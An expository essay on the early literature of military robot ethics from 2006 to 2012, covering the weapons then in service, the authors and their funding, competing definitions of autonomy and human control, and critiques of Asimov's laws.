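# The Founding Texts of Military Robot Ethics, 2006 to 2012

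## The machines, the laws of war and the first authors

Military robot ethics is the part of applied ethics concerned with whether, and on what terms, armed forces may use robots to fight. Its central question is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once someone has activated them. A few officers and defence journalists wrote about such weapons around 2000, but the first sustained arguments came between 2006 and 2012, nearly all from a small group of philosophers, roboticists and defence writers. They had a handful of real machines to look at and took most of their terms from the law and ethics of war.

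### The machines in service around 2007

The best known machine was the Predator, an uninhabited surveillance aircraft that the US military later armed with Hellfire missiles. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, explain that the aircraft could fly itself to a set of GPS coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release a missile. This human control from a distance makes the Predator a tele-operated weapon. John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center and Gerhard Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, date its first deployment to Bosnia in July 1995. By their figures, the US armed forces had 167 uninhabited aircraft in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010.

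On the ground, soldiers mostly used robots for bomb disposal. The PackBot, from the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, fits in a backpack, runs on treads and carries cameras and sometimes an arm. Soldiers used it to find and detonate roadside bombs and to look inside buildings before anyone entered. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent over 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 bombs by 2007.

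SWORDS was an armed version of such machines. The manufacturer Foster-Miller fitted its Talon robot with a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. The robot could navigate by GPS, but a soldier fired its weapons from a safe distance. In April 2008 the press reported that the Army had grounded several units in Iraq. According to early stories, the robots had swung their guns towards friendly soldiers without a command. Later stories contradicted this and reported only malfunctions during development and testing. In a much worse accident in October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14.

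Unlike these American robots, the Phalanx fired on its own. It is a 20 mm gun on a turret, fixed to the deck of a warship, with its own search and tracking radars, and it is the ship's last defence against missiles. Its computer detects an incoming missile, tracks it, evaluates the threat, fires, and then checks whether the missile was destroyed, all without anyone's approval. The US Army used a land version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and Lin and colleagues noted that falling debris could endanger civilians nearby.

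The South Korean sentry gun came closest to what the critics feared, because its targets were people. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. It combines a machine gun with a low-light camera and software. In *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, Kumagai (2007) describes how the software tells humans from animals and objects. It did not have to tell friend from foe, since the South Korean army presumed anyone entering the zone to be an enemy. Lin and colleagues write that either a soldier or the robot itself, in a fully automatic mode, could fire the gun. The automatic mode is evidence of what engineers could build, but it is doubtful how far the army meant to use it. Engadget reported on a trial of two such guns in the zone and described them as under human control, with sensors that kept watch and alerted a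 command centre.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, pointed to LOCAAS, a small turbine-powered munition under development for the US Air Force. Its designers wanted it to search an area of 33 square miles by laser radar, identify targets such as missile launchers, and set its own warhead to one of three configurations before attacking. But according to the Navy study's survey, no fielded system had full autonomy in a wide context as of late 2008. Apart from the Phalanx and perhaps the Korean gun, the early authors were arguing about machines they expected, and they did not all expect the same ones.

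### The legal and moral terms

The laws of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought. The best-known treaties are the Geneva Conventions, which ban the torture of prisoners, for example. Under a 1977 protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, including an armed robot, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. No comprehensive treaty dealt specifically with uninhabited weapons.

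Rules of engagement are narrower than the laws of war. They are a military's own orders on when and how to use force in a given mission, such as an order to hold fire at a checkpoint unless someone shoots first. They can be stricter than the law, but they can also be unlawful, so a robot that follows them perfectly may still break the law. For example, Lin and colleagues consider it arguably unlawful to loosen the rules so that troops can attack across the border of a country with which they are not at war.

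The laws of war rest on just war theory, an older philosophical tradition with two main parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when starting a war is permissible. The usual conditions are a proper authority, a just cause, a right intention, a reasonable chance of success, no remaining peaceful means, and a good that outweighs the evil of fighting. The Navy study's example of a war that failed to meet these conditions is the 1969 "Soccer War" between Honduras and El Salvador, a massive war over a small wrong. *Jus in bello* concerns how a war may be fought. Theorists usually judge the two separately. An American soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam committed a war crime whether or not the United States was right to be fighting there.

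Most of the robot debate concerns two duties within *jus in bello*. Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and never to attack civilians on purpose. It does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. An army may attack a base where doctors, cooks and janitors work if it does not aim at them, though Lin and colleagues add that it should perhaps attack when few of them are there.

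Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Demolishing an apartment block full of residents to kill one sniper would breach it. In the Navy study, the word instead means using no more force than the military goal requires. In its example, attackers may use artillery shells, but not a nuclear weapon, to drive the enemy off a hillside.

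The two definitions of proportionality can lead to different conclusions. If shelling is the least force that will clear a hill of little military value, and a crowded village lies on the slope, the shelling passes the Navy study's test but fails the lawyers'. The study addresses civilian deaths separately, under the doctrine of double effect, which permits a foreseen but unintended harm only if the good achieved is enough to compensate for it. Lin and colleagues found it easy to imagine robots doing at least as well as humans at proportionality, a claim that is much easier to believe about using minimum force than about weighing civilian deaths against military value.

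### Who wrote, for whom and with whose money

The earliest text, *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), came from Italy and drew on contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist in Genoa who had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, led a meeting there in February and March 2006. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON), a European Union network, paid for the project. The roadmap covered all of robotics and addressed the people who design, make and use robots. It had a short chapter on military machines, but Veruggio judged in a companion paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, that military uses were serious enough to need a separate investigation.

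Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, published "Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007. He argued that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly be held responsible for the war crimes they might commit. He wrote for other philosophers and named no outside funder. Sparrow came to the subject through his work on robot pets such as Sony's Aibo. He recalled in an interview for Dabringer's volume that, while writing about them, he noticed how much robotics research the military was funding.

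Some of that military money went to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. His 117-page technical report of 2007, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, set out a design for software that would keep an armed robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In its conclusion, which Schneier (2008) reprinted for a wider public in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The US Army Research Office sponsored the project, which also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public, as Arkin (2009) reported to that office in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. The funding was a modest $300,000 over three years. Arkin told the reporter for Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* that the idea had been "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence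 grants.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote for newspaper readers. He was known to British television audiences from the BBC's *Robot Wars* and held a media fellowship from a British research council. *Robot wars are a reality*, published in the *Guardian* in August 2007, warned against leaving decisions about human death to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid" and called for international legislation and a code of ethics. He repeated the phrase and the call for legislation in *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), written for the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he sought publicity because the military was using uninhabited vehicles to kill.

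Peter Asaro, a philosopher then at Rutgers University, published "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" in a 2008 collection for philosophers of computing. He brought *jus ad bellum* into the discussion by objecting that robots would spare a country's own soldiers and so make its leaders more willing to go to war.

The Navy study is dated 20 December 2008. Its authors were Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, who worked in philosophy, and George Bekey, a veteran roboticist. Their research group at California Polytechnic State University released the study to the public on 2 February 2009. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work under two awards. The authors say they wanted to guide research on military robots responsibly, not to hinder it.

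Three books followed in 2009. Peter W. Singer, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution in Washington, wrote *Wired for War* for general readers. Armin Krishnan, a political scientist who had been studying the privatisation of war, published a legal and ethical survey that shares Sparrow's title, *Killer Robots*. Arkin turned the results of his Army project into *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. In 2012 Lin, Abney and Bekey edited the anthology *Robot Ethics*, which covered many subjects besides war but included *Killing Made Easy*, a chapter on war by Sharkey (2012).

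### A small circle that disagreed

The same people appear repeatedly in this early work. In their preface, Lin and colleagues thank Arkin, Asaro, Canning, Sharkey and Sparrow, among others. According to Cal Poly's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), the project also retained Asaro as a consultant, together with Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who wrote on programming morality into machines. Arkin and Bekey had edited a book together in 1997. Arkin and Sharkey both spoke at a London conference in February 2008, described in the Navy study as one of the first on the ethics of autonomous military systems. In 2010 Dabringer's institute, part of the Austrian defence ministry, collected interviews on the subject with Canning, Allen, Bekey, Sharkey, Krishnan, Singer, Sparrow, Asaro, Veruggio, Arkin and a few others. In his interview, Asaro complained that only a handful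 of groups were organising any work that connected philosophy with real-world computing.

These writers knew one another's arguments well but did not accept them. Sparrow thought it was wrong to deploy armed autonomous robots, while Arkin thought they might come to behave better than soldiers do. Sharkey told Dabringer that Arkin's software would raise more problems than it solved and that he would rather see the money spent on training troops in ethics, though he granted that such work would be needed if the robots proved inevitable. Canning wanted machines to target the enemy's weapons and not the people holding them. Krishnan admitted that Canning was not entirely happy with how Krishnan's book described this idea. Lin and colleagues wrote that the argument about easier wars made by Asaro, their own consultant, had "multiple flaws".

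The two projects with American military money also produced the two most hopeful positions on military robots, but the sample is too small to show that funding shaped the positions. A military office may prefer to fund people who already think the problem can be solved. Asaro took part in a Navy-funded project and kept his objection.

The period ends in November 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons and Human Rights Watch, with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, published a report calling for a ban. Until then, the debate had been mostly among authors. Officials and campaigners now had published positions of their own, and some of the authors joined them. In a *Guardian* column of 3 December 2012, reposted by Robots and Avatars, Sharkey discussed the Human Rights Watch report and argued for prohibition.

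## What the authors meant by an autonomous robot

By the end of 2012, officials and campaigners had positions on autonomous weapons, but people still disagreed about what "autonomous" meant. Smithers, in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that people in robotics and artificial intelligence used the word without a single shared concept, while philosophers and lawyers were more disciplined. The first writers on military robots came from both groups. Some used "autonomous" in a weak sense, for any weapon that selects and attacks its own targets after activation. Sparrow's argument was about machines that are autonomous in a stronger sense. They act on their own reasons, learn from experience and are partly unpredictable as a result. This difference explains several of the writers' disagreements, but not all.

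Five weapons make the definitions easier to compare. The Phalanx, the Predator and the South Korean sentry gun, which has manual and automatic modes, are already familiar. The other two are a landmine, which explodes when something presses on it, and the SLAM-ER, a Boeing cruise missile that Sparrow describes. The SLAM-ER can choose a target once it reaches its area of operations.

### The Navy study's definitions

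Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The word "powered" excludes, for example, a small sensor that drifts on the wind and drops its payload when a heat switch trips. A robot need not travel, but some part of it must move, so a gun on a swivelling turret qualifies. A robot can be partly but not entirely under human control, which excludes a child's remote-controlled car.

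The difficult term in Lin and colleagues' definition of a robot is "thinks", by which they mean that the machine makes some decisions without outside control, enough to give it "an appearance of deliberative thought", whether or not it can really choose. Processing data is not enough, since most electronic devices do that. Whether a machine is a robot therefore depends partly on how it looks to an observer, and two observers could easily disagree about the same missile.

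The authors call a machine autonomous if, once switched on, it can work in at least some areas of the real world for long periods without "external control". They set aside free will, personhood, moral responsibility and whether machines can really think.

A robot runs a program written by somebody outside it. If writing that program counted as "external control," no robot could be autonomous, so Lin and colleagues stipulate that programmers and designers do not count as controllers. By their definition, a machine can be autonomous even if its program fixes everything it will do in given conditions.

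By these definitions, the Phalanx and the sentry gun are robots, and so is the Predator, because it makes some navigational decisions. A landmine is not a robot, because a pressure switch does not think. If a landmine counted, they point out, a trip wire would be a robot too. In their survey of weapons, they allow that a landmine may be autonomous, but in an appendix they call it incoherent to ascribe autonomy to a landmine or a toaster.

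Patrick Hew, an Australian defence scientist, measured autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. A landmine never checks back, so its autonomy is infinite by this measure. In the appendix, Lin and colleagues reply that the measure is no use for ethics, because the ethical issues come from a system's ability to make unforeseen or undesirable choices. This reply is reasonable but fits poorly with their own definition, under which an autonomous machine can be fully predictable.

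Cruise missiles are also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues say they are not robots, at least for now, but also write that a future "smart" mine would be a robot if it could discriminate among targets. By that reasoning, the SLAM-ER, a cruise missile that already had automatic target recognition, is arguably a robot.

### Sparrow's stronger sense

Sparrow tried to separate the two meanings of "autonomous." He wrote that people often call a weapon autonomous when it is only "fire and forget," meaning that it works out its own trajectory or pursues its target to some limited extent after launch. He thought such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

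Sparrow was writing about the next generation of robots, which would act for reasons based on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values. They would form and revise these states themselves and learn from experience. Their behaviour would be somewhat unpredictable, but not random. Sparrow calls an agent autonomous when its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends. The predetermined machine that Lin and colleagues were willing to call autonomous would not meet this definition.

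None of the five weapons passes this test. Sparrow does not discuss the Phalanx or a sentry gun, but both follow fixed procedures. He concludes that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. He treats the use of anti-personnel mines as a separate wrong. A mine has no ends of its own, but nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, because the person who lays it leaves that to chance.

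The SLAM-ER makes his distinction less clear. Later in the paper he writes that "the capacity to choose their own targets" distinguishes autonomous weapons from existing ones. But by his own account the SLAM-ER, which was in production, has that capacity. He must mean more by "choose" than matching a sensor reading to a stored description, but he does not say exactly how much more. He admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious".

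A note in the paper makes the distinction between present and future machines even less clear. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sparrow allows that a robot's reasons need not exist inside it as reasons. They might be an observer's description of the result of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors. But an observer could also describe the Phalanx as firing because it believed a missile was coming. If reasons can be attributed this easily, Sparrow's future machines must differ from present ones mainly in their ability to learn and revise their goals. He returned to the problem in *Robots and Respect*, where he wrote that it is hard to define autonomy broadly enough without begging the central questions.

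### Arkin's working sense

Arkin cared about who decides to fire. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina gave survey respondents two definitions. A robot that is an extension of a soldier is under a human's direct authority, including over its use of lethal force. An autonomous robot needs no direct human involvement except "high-level mission tasking", and it can make its own decisions, including to kill, without human authorisation. The survey asked separately about each kind of robot and about human soldiers. The answers about autonomous robots therefore concern machines that can fire without permission, whether or not they have goals of their own.

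In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that philosophers take autonomy to mean free will and moral agency, while roboticists mean the ability to "designate and engage a target without additional human intervention" after someone has assigned the task. By the roboticists' definition autonomous weapons are not new, and Arkin's examples include the Phalanx, the Patriot air-defence missile and anti-tank mines. In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), he also listed cruise missiles and anti-personnel mines among the weapons that people deploy without directly supervising them. Of the five test cases, only the Predator is clearly outside his definition.

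Others later used the term in much the same sense. According to the *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", so its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. A landmine fits this description if "anything heavy enough" counts as a target profile.

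A yes-or-no definition also hides differences of degree. Krishnan gave weapons autonomy its own chapter in *Killer Robots*, and the publisher describes uninhabited combat aircraft and ground vehicles as "potentially autonomous". Lin and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from bacteria through children and some robots to full moral agents. One could instead grade weapons by their task, as E-International Relations' *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War* does. There, an ordinary cruise missile has very limited autonomy because a human has already picked the one target it must find. The SLAM-ER ranks higher because its target recognition lets it choose a target on arrival. Guarding an area is also a simple task if the machine only has to fire on a fixed set of targets, which describes the sentry gun fairly well.

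The table applies the main definitions to the five cases, with the sentry gun in its automatic mode.

| Weapon | Robot, in the Navy study's sense | Autonomous in the weak sense | Autonomous in the strong sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | Yes | No |
| SLAM-ER | Not by its list, arguably by its definition | Yes | No |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predator | Yes | No, an operator fires | No |
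| Sentry gun | Yes | Yes | No |

### Where the definitions caused disagreement

Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about whether autonomous weapons already existed. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey wrote that all armed robots then in use had a person in the loop to apply lethal force. Arkin wrote soon afterwards that lethal autonomous systems were already here. Both knew the technology well, but Sharkey was writing about "free-ranging" robots, which excludes a gun bolted to a deck, while Arkin counted anything that engages a target without further human intervention.

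Arkin's and Sharkey's definitions affected their views on a ban. Arkin compared banning autonomous weapons to trying to ban artillery or cruise missiles, which is persuasive only if autonomous weapons include the Phalanx and the anti-tank mine. Sharkey wanted to stop free-ranging robots that select people as targets, which armies had not yet deployed. A treaty could in principle prohibit these robots and still allow the Phalanx, so Arkin's examples do not refute him.

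Arkin and Sparrow also disagreed less about responsibility than it seems. Arkin argued that because these systems lack moral agency, a human must always bear responsibility for them, as with other weapons. Sparrow roughly agreed about fire-and-forget weapons. Their dispute is about future machines, which Sparrow expected to be too independent for their commanders to answer for, yet not developed enough to answer for themselves. Arkin's point about moral agency does not rule out such machines, because Sparrow also described them as lacking it.

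Sharkey objected instead that the vocabulary made simple programs sound like agents. He borrowed this complaint from Drew McDermott, an artificial intelligence researcher at Yale, who had warned against "wishful mnemonics", labels such as UNDERSTAND that name what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. McDermott suggested calling the code G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. As a military example, Sharkey cited Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who had told the *New York Times* that robots do not get hungry, are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey replied that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine.

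Sharkey objected to applying words like "ethical", "humane" and "guilt" to robots. He used "autonomous" himself, but the same objection applies to that word. In Arkin and Moshkina's paper, the autonomous robot "reserves the right to make its own local decisions" about lethal force, but only a person or an institution can reserve a right. Sharkey also described robots in human terms when he warned in 2008 of a world where "robots decide who, where and when to kill".

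Dropping such language would not make the machines easier to predict. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, responding to Sharkey's warnings, described current robots as too simple-minded to comprehend anything, yet acting on internal rules that may be complex and even unknowable to an outside observer. Sparrow's strong sense of autonomy combines unpredictability with having reasons, but a machine can be unpredictable without having reasons.

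### In, on and out of the loop

Another way to classify weapons is by what people do while the weapon operates. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

The Predator has a human in the loop, as does the sentry gun in manual mode. The landmine does not, and neither does the SLAM-ER after launch, unless a data link lets the crew call it off. The Phalanx and the automatic sentry gun are harder to classify because it depends on whether someone is watching and has time to act. Lin and colleagues asked how much time a supervising soldier would need to override a robot's decision to fire. Against an incoming missile there may be almost none, which would leave a sailor who is officially on the loop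 out of it in practice. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which Conn (2016) quotes in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, avoids this difficulty by counting weapons with a human override as autonomous.

Sparrow doubted that humans would stay in the loop for long. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which planned a largely robotic force, had assured him that an operator would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow replied that the military reasons for building such machines are also reasons to let them fire without approval. Combat was getting faster, and an enemy could jam or attack the link to the operator. Once one country had such weapons, others would have a strong incentive to copy it. Sparrow also argued that a human's approval may mean little. A fighter pilot who sees only icons that software has marked as friend or foe makes the final decision, but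 depends on the software to make it well.

Arkin, by contrast, wrote in his chapter for UNODA that a human is still in the loop with an autonomous robot at the highest level, because a commander defines its mission. This is true, but by that standard nearly every weapon ever made has a human in the loop, including a minefield that an officer ordered. He also reported that an advisory board had told the Pentagon in 2012 to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy.

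### Which arguments need the strong sense

Most of the arguments in this literature assume only the weak sense of autonomy. Any weapon that selects its own targets raises the question of whether it can tell a combatant from a civilian, including a landmine, which cannot. Arkin's hope that robots would break the laws of war less often than soldiers requires a machine that follows rules reliably, but not one that understands them. Sharkey's call for a ban also relies on the weak sense. Asaro's worry that robots make wars easier to start applies even to weapons that are not autonomous in the weak sense, such as the Predator, which keeps its crew out of danger while a human decides on every shot.

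The Navy study's first-generation problem is that a new robot's errors become known only after it has made them. The problem depends on the robot being unpredictable, not on its having reasons for what it does. Lin and colleagues note that no single programmer knows the whole of a program with millions of lines, and that if engineers could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it in.

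Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's war crimes requires autonomy in the strong sense, as does any serious talk of punishing robots or giving them rights. But Sharkey raised a version of the responsibility problem that doesn't require it and could already arise with the SLAM-ER. When a robot kills the wrong people, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it might be at fault, and it may be very hard to tell which.

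## The roboethics roadmaps and the rejection of Asimov's laws

"Robot ethics" can mean the duties of the people who build and use robots, the rules that engineers write into a robot, or a morality that the robot has of its own. If an armed robot shoots a child, the first meaning raises the question of who built it, tested it and sent it there, and the second raises the question of which rule was missing or badly written. Asking whether the robot itself did wrong makes sense only if robots can have a morality of their own. The early writers did not always keep these questions apart, and some switched from one to another partway through an argument.

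### The Italian roadmap

Gianmarco Veruggio's roboethics movement focused on people. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wrote that researchers in nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". He wanted roboticists to start earlier. In 2004 he chaired the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, recall that roboticists and humanities scholars met there for two days at Villa Nobel to found a new branch of applied ethics. According to Georgia Tech, the early workshops also drew representatives of the Vatican, the Geneva Convention and Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons.

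The organisers of the Genoa meeting that produced the EURON roadmap picked participants for their earlier work on the ethics of technology, their interest in applied ethics and their "cross-cultural attitude". Each prepared a major contribution in their own field and a few more on other topics, even ones they knew little about. Veruggio called the result a preliminary list of sensitive problems and insisted that it could not be a declaration of principles, because nobody had authorised the participants to draw one up.

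Veruggio looked only ten years ahead. He thought it premature to discuss consciousness, free will or emotions in robots, so he also left out the question of whether it is wrong to treat robots as slaves. His subject was the people who make and use robots, but he did not rule out an "artificial ethics" inside the robot's control system. He thought the groundwork for it would be missing until roboethics had become established in society.

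The participants disagreed about what a robot is, and Veruggio recorded four views. Many people consider robots mere machines, which would make roboethics a kind of engineering ethics. José Galván saw an ethical dimension in robots because humans make them to extend human powers. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued that an artificial agent can do good or evil, and so count as a moral agent, without having free will, mental states or responsibility. J. Storrs Hall expected robots to become a new species, morally better than people. All four views are compatible with designers having duties, which is probably why such a mixed group could produce a document together.

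The roadmap covers eight fields, including humanoids, factory robots and toys, and lists benefits, problems and recommendations for each. For humanoids, Veruggio asked for serial numbers, recorders like an aircraft's black box, and controls that let operators limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly.

Military robots take up about one page out of 42. Veruggio divided them into intelligent weapons, robot soldiers and "superhumans". The weapons include autonomous tanks, intelligent bombs and missiles, uninhabited aircraft and autonomous submarines. The robot soldiers are humanoids that would replace human soldiers one for one in city fighting, patrols and surveillance, with no change to the surroundings or the rules of engagement. The superhumans are human soldiers with exoskeletons and artificial sensors.

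He listed four benefits: superior strength in operations, fewer deaths in the army using the robots, better performance from augmented soldiers, and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans". Ronald Arkin later built his research programme on the last of these. The problems he listed were that robots might not cope with the complexity of a hostile setting, that machines that learn are unpredictable, and that it would be unclear who is liable for misbehaviour or crimes. He added that people in mixed human-robot teams might suffer psychologically, that it might be hard to tell humans from robots, and that augmentation might overstress and dehumanise soldiers.

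Veruggio made three recommendations. He wanted public debate on "the dynamics and problems facing democracies", more critical thinking among roboticists on military projects so that they would watch for threats to humankind, and working groups inside existing organisations to check that robots complied with international regulations. None of these would stop or even delay a weapon. He did not ask for a ban, a human in the loop or a testing standard. He also did not carry over the black box and the operator's limit on autonomy from the chapter on humanoids, although his robot soldiers were humanoids too.

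The weakness is partly deliberate, because Veruggio left military robots to a separate investigation. He mentioned their possible use against populations without such technology, a concern that the military chapter omits. He also believed, a year before the South African cannon accident, that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with "dramatic situations".

### South Korea's charter

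In March 2007 the South Korean government announced a Robot Ethics Charter, which The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described as possibly the first government-backed ethical code for robots. Shim Hak-bong, who managed the commerce ministry's robot team, told Reuters that the code was for robots as well as their users and manufacturers. National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) reported that it would include guidelines on ethical standards to program into robots, along with rules on data protection and on tracing each machine. The drafters also wanted to protect robots from human abuse. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that the charter would also set ethical standards for rebuilding and destroying robots.

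The press disagreed about who was writing South Korea's charter. Reuters counted 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists, while BBC News (2007) reported a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. Reuters and The New York Sun both expected the drafters to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A charter that applied those laws literally would have outlawed the country's sentry gun, unless it exempted the army.

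In *Model behaviour*, a comment in *The Engineer* magazine, Veruggio welcomed the plan but expected it to take longer than the ministry hoped. He wrote that a charter should contain answers, and roboethics was still trying to identify the right questions. The ministry had promised the charter for 2007, but in December 2008 Lin and colleagues noted that it had "yet to materialize".

### Asimov's laws and the Navy study's objections

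Asimov introduced the Three Laws of Robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law prohibits a robot from injuring a human or standing by while a human comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. In 1985 he added a Zeroth Law, ranked above the rest, which extends the First Law's protection from individuals to humanity.

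Asimov needed laws that would go wrong in interesting ways, and most of the Navy study's objections come from his own fiction. Lin and colleagues first object that a robot can cause harm through ignorance, for example by bringing someone a glass of water full of dangerous bacteria. Asimov's 1957 rewording forbids only what the robot knows will hurt someone, which excuses the robot but doesn't protect the person who drinks the water. A criminal can also exploit the rewording by having one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it, so that none of them knows enough to refuse.

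Lin and colleagues use the dynamite example to illustrate what is wrong with rule-based ethics, since every robot follows the rules and people still die. I doubt that the rules are to blame. A robot that chose its actions by their expected consequences would also light the cord if it did not know about the dynamite.

Lin and colleagues next criticize the First Law's clause about inaction. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that followed the clause strictly would spend its time preventing minor risks, such as the small chance of cancer from working near X-ray machines, and never get to its job. Asimov considered a First Law without the clause, but Lin and colleagues give a military example of how that version fails. A robot starts an automatic firing sequence, and a noncombatant then wanders into the line of fire. The robot could stop the gun, but the shortened law doesn't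 oblige it to.

One could reply that the robot is still harming the person, since it started the gun. That seems right to me, but the shortened law doesn't specify which effects of a robot's earlier actions still count as its own doing, or for how long, so a programmer would have to.

Even a well-worded rule is useless if the robot cannot tell when it applies. Suppose a robot sees someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier. The First Law requires it to step in if the person is an enemy, but it should stay out of the way if the person is a surgeon. Lin and colleagues point out that the robot would need to understand a lot about context and human psychology to tell which it is. The Zeroth Law, which would let a robot kill individuals to save humanity, is even harder to apply because they see no way for the robot to determine that humanity is in danger.

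The laws can also conflict. Two people may give incompatible orders, or protecting one person may mean hurting another, and Asimov's robots sometimes freeze as a result. A designer could treat the laws as considerations to weigh instead of strict limits. The robot would then be able to act, but Lin and colleagues worry that it might also talk itself into conduct that the designer wanted to forbid outright. (The robot does not literally talk itself into anything. It would assign the forbidden act a high enough score.)

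Finally, armies will want autonomous robots to use lethal force against people, which the First Law forbids. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes the laws "simply inapplicable to the military context", even if all the other problems were solved. Narrowing the First Law to protect only civilians would not fix it, because the robot would again have to tell civilians from combatants, much as the principle of discrimination in the laws of war requires. If the inaction clause stayed in, the robot might also have to obstruct its own side's attacks whenever civilians were at risk.

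This objection rules out using Asimov's laws to program a weapon, but it does not show that anyone should build the weapon. Someone who thinks machines should never kill people could agree that the two conflict and reject the weapon rather than the laws.

### Clarke's repairs

Roger Clarke, a specialist in information systems, tried to repair the laws in a two-part article of 1993 and 1994. His extended set, which Lin and colleagues reproduce, keeps Asimov's ranking of the laws and fills some of the gaps. A Meta-Law forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. The Second Law now requires a robot to obey robots that outrank it as well as humans, and the Third requires it to protect those robots. A new Fourth Law requires it to carry out its programmed duties, and a Procreation Law forbids it to help design or build a robot that is not subject to the laws.

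This set of laws suits an army no better than Asimov's did, even though it includes a chain of command among robots. A robot still may not injure a human unless the law protecting humanity requires it. Programmed duties come last, below self-preservation, so a robot programmed to scout under fire would have to turn back unless somebody had ordered it forward or human lives were at stake. An army would probably want duties to rank above self-preservation, and Lin and colleagues expect self-preservation to matter less for robots than for soldiers.

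Clarke admitted that serious problems remained even after he had rewritten the laws more carefully. They did not settle whom to consult about a robot's effects, who would check its quality, who would pay for damage, or how to handle complaints and enforce the rules, all of which are jobs for people and institutions.

### Rules for people instead

In *Beyond Asimov*, the American engineers Murphy and Woods (2009) called the First Law "already an anachronism" because armies were arming robots. They added that robots could not reliably recognise humans and often relied on heat and motion to find them. The Second Law assumed that a robot could understand whatever people told it, which was beyond the robots of 2009. Many expensive robots could not follow the Third Law because they had no means of protecting themselves, although engineers had known since the 1960s how to stop a remotely driven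 machine from hitting things.

Murphy and Woods's main complaint was that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety. After an accident, people look for whoever built the device badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Using a distinction from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, the two argued that Asimov's laws assume "functional morality", meaning that the robot can make moral decisions itself. The laws neglect "operational morality", which ties what a robot does to the decisions of the people who make, commission and use it. In an interview for Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods complained that the culture's view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

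Murphy and Woods proposed three replacements for Asimov's laws. First, people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Second, a robot must respond to people in a way that fits their roles. For example, it might ignore a hacker and ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's confirmation. Third, a robot needs enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly to a human or another machine.

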